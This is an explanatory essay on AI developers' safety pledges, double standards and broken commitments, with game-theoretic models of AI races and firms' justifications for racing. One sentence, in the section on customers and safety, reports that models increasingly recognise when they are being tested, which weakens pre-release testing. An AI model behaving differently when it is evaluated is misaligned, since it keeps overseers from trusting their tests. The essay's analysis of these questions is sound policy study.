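# Double standards and broken safety commitments in the competition to build AI

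## What counts as a double standard and what counts as defection

Companies competing to build advanced AI have made many public safety promises, most of them since 2023, and they often ask their rivals to promise as much or more. In July 2025 one of these companies, Elon Musk's xAI, released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which a developer normally describes what a new model can do and what dangers testing found. Nolan noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) that Musk had called AI an existential threat since 2014 and had campaigned for stricter regulation.

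An observer could accuse xAI of hypocrisy here, because its owner wanted tougher rules for the industry, and of breaking its word, because xAI had signed an international pledge to report on its models. These accusations need different evidence, and a company or government can be guilty of either one alone.

A *safety commitment* is a public statement by a company or state that it will do something, or refrain from doing something, to reduce risk from AI. A speech that only warns about the dangers of AI is not a commitment, because it contains no promise that anyone could later check.

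A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, a level that rises as models improve. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which companies signed at the summit in May 2024, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

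A *frontier safety policy* is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Companies give these documents different names, but the contents overlap a good deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development, specify when tests happen and allow for later changes. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

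### A test for double standards

A *double standard* means holding a rival to a rule while exempting oneself, without a difference that one would accept as an excuse from the rival. Three things have to be true of the party:

1. It has stated a rule for others.
2. Its own conduct falls outside that rule.
3. It would reject the same excuse if a rival offered it.

A company that publicly demands that competitors test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and then releases its own model untested, seems to break its own rule. The rule is specific enough to check, unlike a general plea for "responsible AI". But if the company asked only for tests of frontier models, and its own model was small and far behind the frontier, it has done nothing that it told others not to do.

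Suppose a company skips six weeks of testing before releasing a frontier model, and explains that a rival was about to release first and the delay would have lost it the market. Now suppose the rival had skipped its own tests and given the same explanation. The company is applying a double standard if it would have called the rival reckless. If it would have accepted the explanation, it has a lax rule but applies it evenly.

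This last step is the weak point of the test because it depends on what a company would have said. An accused company can always claim that it would have excused a competitor for the same thing. The best evidence against that claim is what the company has already said about rivals or about the excuse in general. For example, Anthropic (2023) rejected one popular excuse in a footnote to the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wrote that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Having written that, Anthropic cannot use its rivals' dangerous models as an excuse without explaining what changed.

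Complaints about rivals serve as evidence in the same way. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that Grok had "no system card", as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported. OpenAI and Google had also released models that year before publishing the accompanying cards, according to Nolan. OpenAI had therefore broken Barak's rule too if he meant that the card should be out on release day, but not if he meant only that developers should publish one at some point. Barak was posting for himself and wrote that he had hesitated to criticise a competitor, so his post is weak evidence of what OpenAI as a company would accept from others.

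The evidence that Musk applied a double standard is weaker than it first appears. He had asked for stricter regulation and higher safety standards in general, but Nolan does not quote him demanding system cards from anyone. xAI also gave no excuse that could be tested by applying it to a rival, because its representatives did not answer questions about whether a card existed. His company's conduct did not match his warnings, but showing a double standard would require a more specific demand from him.

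Calls for legislation are harder to judge. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones, while Anthropic began a trial of a 14-day wait, as InfoQ reported in *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic's own wait is shorter than the one it proposes, but this is not a double standard, because the proposed law would bind Anthropic as well. Anthropic would be applying a double standard if it attacked a rival for waiting only 14 days.

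### Broken promises

*Defection* means breaking a commitment, or racing while others hold back under a shared understanding. It does not depend on what the party asked of others. The imaginary company with the untested model has defected only if it had promised to test its own models. If it only lectured others, it has applied a double standard but has not defected.

A developer can also defect without applying a double standard. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. The article does not report that the three demanded such access from competitors. They would be an example of defection without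 a double standard if they had promised access before each release and then released models without it. The report is second-hand, though, and whether they defected depends on the exact terms of the agreement.

With Grok 4, too, the charge of a broken promise is stronger than the charge of a double standard. xAI was among the sixteen companies that signed the commitments in Seoul, which included a commitment to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. On his account, then, xAI ran the tests but didn't publish them. The commitments let signatories withhold details of how they carried out their safety processes where publication would raise risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit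 to society. They also set no deadline for reports on individual models. xAI could have cited the exception or the lack of a deadline in its defense. Nolan doesn't report that it did, and without such a defense the missing card looks like defection.

The other kind of defection, racing while others hold back, requires a shared understanding that all of them will hold back, and one company's restraint does not create one. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department stopped using them. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI took business that its rival had given up on principle, and critics thought its terms left wide room for surveillance. But nothing in the account suggests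 that the two companies had agreed to refuse together, so on that evidence the deal was not defection.

### Revised, lapsed and unsigned promises

Three situations resemble defection closely enough to cause confusion.

A company that announces a policy change before acting on it has revised its policy, not defected from it. The Seoul signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve" and promised to publish any changes with their reasons. Anthropic set itself a stricter procedure in 2023. Its board had to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in the company's governance, and the change had to appear in the published policy before it took effect. A company that skips a required test in March and removes the requirement from its policy in April has defected and then covered it up.

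Openly revising a safety commitment can still do a lot of damage. A company that can rewrite its promise at will is bound only until the next rewrite, and outsiders who relied on the promise may justifiably feel cheated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest of them had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. Weakening a commitment and breaking it may leave the public equally exposed, but they are different evidence about whether to believe the company's next announcement.

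A promise may also expire under its own terms. The seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the text in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. A signatory that stops following the commitments once such a law applies to it has not defected. A change of government does not meet this condition. The White House later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody undid the companies' commitments.

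A commitment's scope is also a condition, and it complicates the White House case. In its July 2023 fact sheet, the White House announced that the companies would test "their AI systems before their release", with no limit on which systems. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) keeps this wording. In the full text, however, commitments about particular models cover only models more powerful overall than any yet released. Read literally, this let a company slightly behind the leaders release model after model untested without breaking its promise. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the measure to the signatory's own most advanced model, as Wang and colleagues note. That brings each new best model from a trailing company within scope. The same untested release could therefore breach the September wording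 but not the July wording.

Some companies write conditions about their rivals into their promises. In early 2026, Anthropic openly revised its policy, replacing a firm promise with a conditional one. It would now delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had "a significant lead", as quoted by Axios.

Finally, a company cannot defect from a commitment it never signed. xAI did not join the White House commitments, so releasing Grok 4 without a report did not break them, whether or not it broke the Seoul pledge. Similarly, a company that signed late did not defect by what it did before signing. The UK government added organisations to the Seoul list after the summit, according to the update notice on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. A tally of broken promises therefore makes companies that promise little look better than they should. Staying out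 may be worse for the public than signing and falling short, but it is a different fault from defection.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these descriptions fits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers' policies, found commitments too vague to tell whether the companies had kept them. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score any company, and they acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. It is fairest to call a case "unknown" when the wording or the evidence doesn't settle it.

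### Whom a commitment binds and what backs it

Commitments differ in how many parties they bind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company as "unilaterally adopting" its 2023 policy and says it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Asking others to follow a rule that one already follows is the opposite of a double standard. The White House and Seoul commitments cover a large part of the industry. States can also commit themselves, alone or jointly. In July 2023 the Biden administration promised to develop an executive order and pursue legislation on AI. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

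How a company is held to a commitment matters at least as much. Most commitments rest on reputation alone, so a company that breaks one risks bad press and the loss of some customers or staff. A contract goes further by giving the other party a claim if the terms are broken. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, required agreements that held its distribution partners, the firms that resell access to its models, to the same or similar safety measures. Laws add penalties. Inspection, such as the testing before deployment that developers agreed to at Bletchley, gives outsiders information they could not otherwise get.

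Penalties and inspection solve separate problems, since a fine deters little if no one can detect the breach, and an inspector who finds a breach may have no power to punish it. The White House commitments came with neither, and Wang and colleagues call the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. They also give the case for voluntary measures, which let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and follow common practices across countries with different legal systems. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had stalled regulation for years, and argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. That counterfactual is hard to test, but he is right that a signatory that wants to keep its promise has a reason to want the promise made binding on everyone.

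Legislators have begun to do some of this. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties, and Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that a few jurisdictions were turning some safety practices into legal requirements, though most remained voluntary. In the United States, the largest AI companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. No new laws or real enforcement had followed by the start of December, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

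The main commitments, in order of date:

| Date | Commitment | Whom it binds | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments on testing, security and public reporting | Seven companies at first, sixteen by July 2024 | Reputation |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety policy | One company, plus its distribution partners | Reputation; contract for the partners |
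| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Sixteen companies at first, more by February 2025 | Reputation |
| 2025 to 2026 | EU law and US state law on advanced AI | Companies within each law's scope | Law |
| September 2026 | White House accord | The largest US AI companies | Reputation |

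## Why rivals prefer that others show restraint

Most AI safety commitments are enforced only by reputation, so whether a developer keeps them depends largely on its incentives. Economists study such incentives with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Even very simple games can explain why a company or government would want a rival to hold back without doing so itself.

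### Two games

In this hypothetical case, two developers each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or to hold back. *Restraint* here means slowing, limiting or withholding the development or release of AI for safety reasons. The letters in the table are the standard labels for the four payoffs. The numbers are made up, and only their order and the gaps between them matter.

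| A developer's position | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| T: it races and the rival restrains | 5 | 3 |
| R: both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| P: both race | 2 | 2 |
| S: it restrains and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival shows restraint, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 that mutual restraint brings.

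In the *assurance game*, which some writers call a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, a side that races alone gets only 3, perhaps because it risks a disaster that would hit it too. Each side now does best to restrain itself if the other does, but still does best to race if the other races. Both restraining and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

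How confident does a developer in the assurance game have to be before restraint makes sense? Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is the expected gain from matching a rival that restrains, and the right side is the expected loss from restraining against a rival that races. Solving for p gives

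p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the numbers in the table, this threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back should race even though it would prefer that both held back, because racing is worth 2.6 on average and restraint 2.4. In the prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative, so no value of p is high enough to make restraint the better choice.

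A developer's best choice differs between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, but in both it does better if its rival shows restraint. This is true whether the developer races, because T exceeds P, or holds back, because R exceeds S. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gains 3 points from the rival's restraint if it races and 4 if it holds back. In the assurance game, it gains 1 and 4.

The payoffs therefore give a developer reason to demand restraint from its rival alone, even if it is not acting in bad faith. It can sincerely believe that the rival is moving too fast and also benefit if the rival slows down. Because the demand is useful to the developer whatever it plans to do itself, the rival can infer little about those plans from the demand.

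A developer can want its rival to hold back without applying a double standard. But both sides face the same payoffs in these games, so a developer that excuses its own racing because it would lose out by holding back alone has to accept the same excuse from its rival. Developers that warn a worse actor would otherwise lead are claiming that the two sides differ.

### Repeated play

Real developers release models year after year and can react to each other, which makes restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both developers show restraint until one of them races, after which both race forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now.

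Restraining forever is worth R / (1 − δ). Racing brings T once and then P in every later round, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Here that is (5 − 4) / (5 − 2), or 1/3. A developer that abandons restraint gains 1 point once but loses 2 points in every later round, so even a fairly impatient developer should show restraint.

A prize that looks decisive makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 5, δ would have to reach 16/18, or about 0.89. And if the winner became so powerful that nobody could retaliate, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it.

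A short horizon also makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because δ depends partly on the chance of another round. If that chance is only 30%, δ cannot exceed 0.3 and mutual restraint fails. It also fails if both sides know which round is the last. Each side does better by racing in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A developer that expects AI to transform the world within two years would expect few more rounds in which rivals could retaliate.

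Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. If a rival needs three rounds to notice that a developer has started racing, the developer collects T three times before any punishment. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.69.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

A choice between racing and restraint leaves out how far a developer cuts its precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, treated safety as a matter of degree. Much of the later work on AI races starts from their model, which goes as follows:

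1. Each of several teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and there is only one winner.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
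5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the second by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. The second team would then win with an AI that works with probability of about s − d, so overtaking is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays only if

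s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as d/e without tempting the second team to overtake. A lower level would only raise the leader's own risk, so the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and d/e. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result, reasoning that beyond this point the gain from winning would not compensate the second team for the extra risk.

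With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

The leader wins in all these cases. It cuts safety only because of what the second team might do. If it could be sure that the second team would take full precautions, it could do the same and still win. As in the simpler games, each team therefore has reason to want the other to show restraint, except that when e = 1 the second team gets nothing however careful the leader is.

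Armstrong and colleagues also compared different numbers of teams and different amounts of information. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the risk here because they shrink the expected capability gap between the best team and the second best, which is μ / (n + 1) for n teams. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

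Unexpectedly, teams were safest when they knew nothing about capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. However, the results in the text don't fully support the abstract's claim that more knowledge means more danger. For example, with two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

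### How newer models revise the 2013 results

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot react to what they learn. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change their speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

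Their main result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race ahead of the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on where the firms currently stand. If it is above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium, but the firms can sustain pacing, an equilibrium in which they keep level with the safety threshold. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are possible equilibria, as in the assurance game.

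In one of their examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. A leader facing a rival that never slows down gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms would do better if they both slowed down.

Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, because both firms stand to lose everything. Faster safety progress and more patience also help. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because when Fudenberg and Koh hid each firm's newest capabilities for a fixed time, a firm could build a larger lead before its rival responded. For an intermediate range of hazards, restraint can be sustained only if the delay is short enough.

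This reverses the 2013 model's practical lesson about information. Knowing that a rival is close can tempt a team that chooses only once to skimp on safety, but firms that can respond to each other need to see what their rivals are doing. Developers adjust their plans all the time, so the newer model seems closer to their situation. The older one may still describe a final sprint, when nobody expects to have time to react.

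The finding about the number of rivals has held up better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab competes for a commercial prize and takes into account only the third of the danger from its speed that it would bear itself. Adding more labs makes each one race harder, provided that the total danger at a given level of research does not depend on the number of labs.

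In Gan's model, racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The difference in risk arises because the labs compete for the prize and because they neglect the danger they share. Gan attributes 65% of it to the competition, averaging over the two orders in which these causes can be removed.

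These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so whatever the other forces do not explain is attributed to the contest. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's share falls to 44%.

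The model's most important result for one-sided demands is that when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. The rivals' response also depends on how the prize works, and it may not reinforce the first lab's restraint.

### Which game are AI developers playing?

Many people who argue that a slowdown is impossible assume a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models one version. Two countries compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to managing risk. Both accelerate when the advantage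 of being first outweighs the perceived risks of haste. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the countries is certain to build AGI, so restraint can affect only which country builds it and how dangerous the result is. Someone who thinks both countries could stop will not accept this assumption.

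Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous to everyone that it is better described as a trust dilemma. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Their payoff table becomes a trust dilemma after they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of deterrence and cooperation, so the choice of game depends on a judgement about how much mutual restraint is worth.

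The disagreement is mostly about whether T is larger than R. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares them using a simple model. Each side gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone gains W with probability 1 − q and suffers a loss D with probability q. Building it alone is therefore worse than mutual restraint when q exceeds W / (W + D). This threshold is 50% if the loss is as large as the gain, and 10% if the loss is nine times as large.

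Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found a lower threshold in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a model of two states in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Under their formulas, when the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, racing is the only stable outcome if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in an assurance game, where each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above about 8.9 times, a state does better to pause even if the other races.

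At the same 15% risk, the LessWrong formula requires a catastrophe to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The gap arises because mutual restraint in the post means that nobody ever wins anything, while a state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model keeps its chance of a safe win and so gives up much less. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. But the reasoning doesn't depend on who made it, and it suggests that an offer to slow down and continue later should be easier to accept than a permanent ban.

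Roussel and colleagues find that when one state is well ahead, in some cases it would pause but the laggard would race, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake. The leader then has good reason to ask for restraint, but the laggard has little incentive to agree.

The answer depends on what the people in charge believe. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. If they mean those estimates, and consider a takeover at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they are in an assurance game. But how they weigh the two outcomes is a guess, and a reader of the post objected that someone who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing might value winning very highly.

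Rivals' conduct doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game either. The prisoner's dilemma predicts that everyone will race, but everyone also races in an assurance game when nobody is confident enough that the others will hold back. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and Fudenberg and Koh report that other heads of American AI firms supported the call. This fits both games too, because in each of them both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The common claim that AI is a prisoner's dilemma is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

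The two games call for different remedies. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by racing even if it fully trusts its rival, so a penalty or something else has to change the payoffs. In the assurance game, it may be enough that each side can check on the other. Philip Root's models for RAND, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also allow for a change from one situation to the other, since accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

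### One winner, and customers who care about safety

The 2013 model has a single winner, but a race does not require one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits side by side with no finishing line, and they may still race. A single winner does raise the stakes, however. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the harm from a catastrophe needed to make mutual restraint stable falls from about 1.6 to 0.8 times the value of a safe win. So a government or company that describes AI as a contest with one decisive winner makes restraint look less reasonable for both sides, whether or not the description is true.

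These models also leave out customers who prefer safe products. In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety slows a team down, and Gan excludes sales from the labs' final payoffs. If buyers rewarded safety enough, restraint would become the better choice whatever the rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would happen if S rose from 0 to 2.5 and T fell from 5 to 3.5.

Companies have some reason to expect a reward for restraint. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hold back adoption. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies evidently thought they could take some precautions and still compete.

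Customers will pay mainly for safety that they can see and that benefits them, such as a model that does not leak their data or delete their files. Protection against a global catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who buy from a careless competitor, and it is hard to judge from outside the company. Bengio and colleagues note that even testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested. It is still unclear whether safer AI sells better overall. Even if everyday reliability does increase sales, that would not show that customers will pay for protection against the worst risks.

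### Evidence of competitive pressure

AI experts regard competitive pressure as a serious danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. Competition between developers or states, which leads them to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity among 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if current practices continue.

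That estimate fell to about 7% when the experts assumed that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, one of the largest drops for any risk. The experts may think competition is relatively easy to control, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a high estimate also has more room to fall. The survey didn't specify these efforts, so different experts probably had different policies in mind.

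Saeri and colleagues describe the same problem modeled in the games. A developer that slows down for safety loses ground to its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to society. The survey did not cover whether developers would race against a rival they knew would hold back, which is where the two games differ. Its probabilities are also opinions, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate them from.

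*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives more direct evidence of how people react to a rival. In the experiment, 338 participants played a simple race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it increased the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

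The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful under a 90% maximum than under a 60% maximum, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had just made one, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest statistical model. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

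Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so someone should test them again. The participants were not running AI companies, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, players who copy an opponent's last move are reacting to what the opponent did, which they would have no reason to do in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If developers behave similarly, a company that cuts its own safety tests makes its rivals more likely to cut theirs, whatever it asks of them in public.

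## How developers and governments justify exempting themselves

A developer can claim an exemption that its rivals cannot only if it differs from them in some way that matters. Developers usually claim that someone worse would lead if they stopped. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives a short version of this argument. Anthropic concedes that it is building what might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than leave that position to developers who care less about safety.

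### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever we do.
2. Whoever leads will shape the outcome.
3. We are more careful than whoever would lead in our place.
4. So our restraint would raise the total risk, while our rivals' restraint would lower it.

Anyone who accepts this argument can feel consistent asking rivals to slow down while racing ahead themselves. But its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, because joining a race can also make everyone else go faster.

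Let x be the chance of catastrophe if the party making the argument leads, and y the chance if its rival leads. Let w be the chance that the party ends up ahead if it joins the race, and a the risk that its presence adds by making everyone hurry. Without the party, the total risk is y. With it, the total risk is

wx + (1 − w)y + a,

so joining lowers the risk only if

w(y − x) > a.

Suppose the rival would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time if it led, and the party only 20%. If the party has a 40% chance of leading, joining lowers the overall risk from 30% to 26%. But if joining also adds 5 percentage points through haste, the risk rises to 31%, even though the party is more careful than its rival.

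The party's presence could also make rivals more careful, by setting an example or by helping to pass good laws. Dubach's essay *Two Anthropics* treats this "race to the top" as one half of Anthropic's founding thesis, and the claim that AI is coming anyway as the other. If the party's influence on rivals were good enough, *a* would be negative, and the party could reduce the total risk even with little chance of leading.

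The premise that AI is inevitable is often true only in a sense too weak to justify an exemption. Perhaps nobody can stop AI forever, but a lot depends on when it arrives. A company that brings it forward by two years leaves two fewer years for safety research.

### From Google to OpenAI to everyone else

OpenAI's founders justified building AI by pointing to Google. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", he wrote in the email, which is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Tom's Hardware reports that Musk wrote the following year that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress"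 and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

OpenAI's founders meant to enter the race before they asked for rules on it. In June 2015 Altman suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the rules would have exempted their own laboratory, so this was not a double standard. In an email that OpenAI has published, Altman also proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity".

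By 2017 the founders had begun to worry about each other. That September one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk about Musk's concern that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to an email archived by Internal Tech Emails. The same fear applied to Musk. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on AI and political power, quotes a warning that controlling the company that controlled AGI would let him become a dictator "if he chose to".

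Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, came to distrust the company's leaders. He left and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues because he wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune (2023). The Decoder reports that Amodei has since said it would not work to have a boss "whose motivations are not sincere". In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people when "you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026). He made these remarks years later and about a competitor, so they are better evidence of how he justifies Anthropic than of what OpenAI was like.

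Musk used the argument again in July 2023, this time about OpenAI as well as Google. He announced xAI after accusing both companies of developing AI without considering the risks to humans, The Tribune reported. He said he had founded OpenAI as a "counterweight" to Google, but it was now "super closed source and frankly voracious for profit", according to CMSWire. He argued that AGI was going to happen, and that by participating instead of watching he could create an alternative that was "hopefully better". He had signed a call for a pause in AI development only months earlier, which Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member, criticised in an interview with Fortune (2023).

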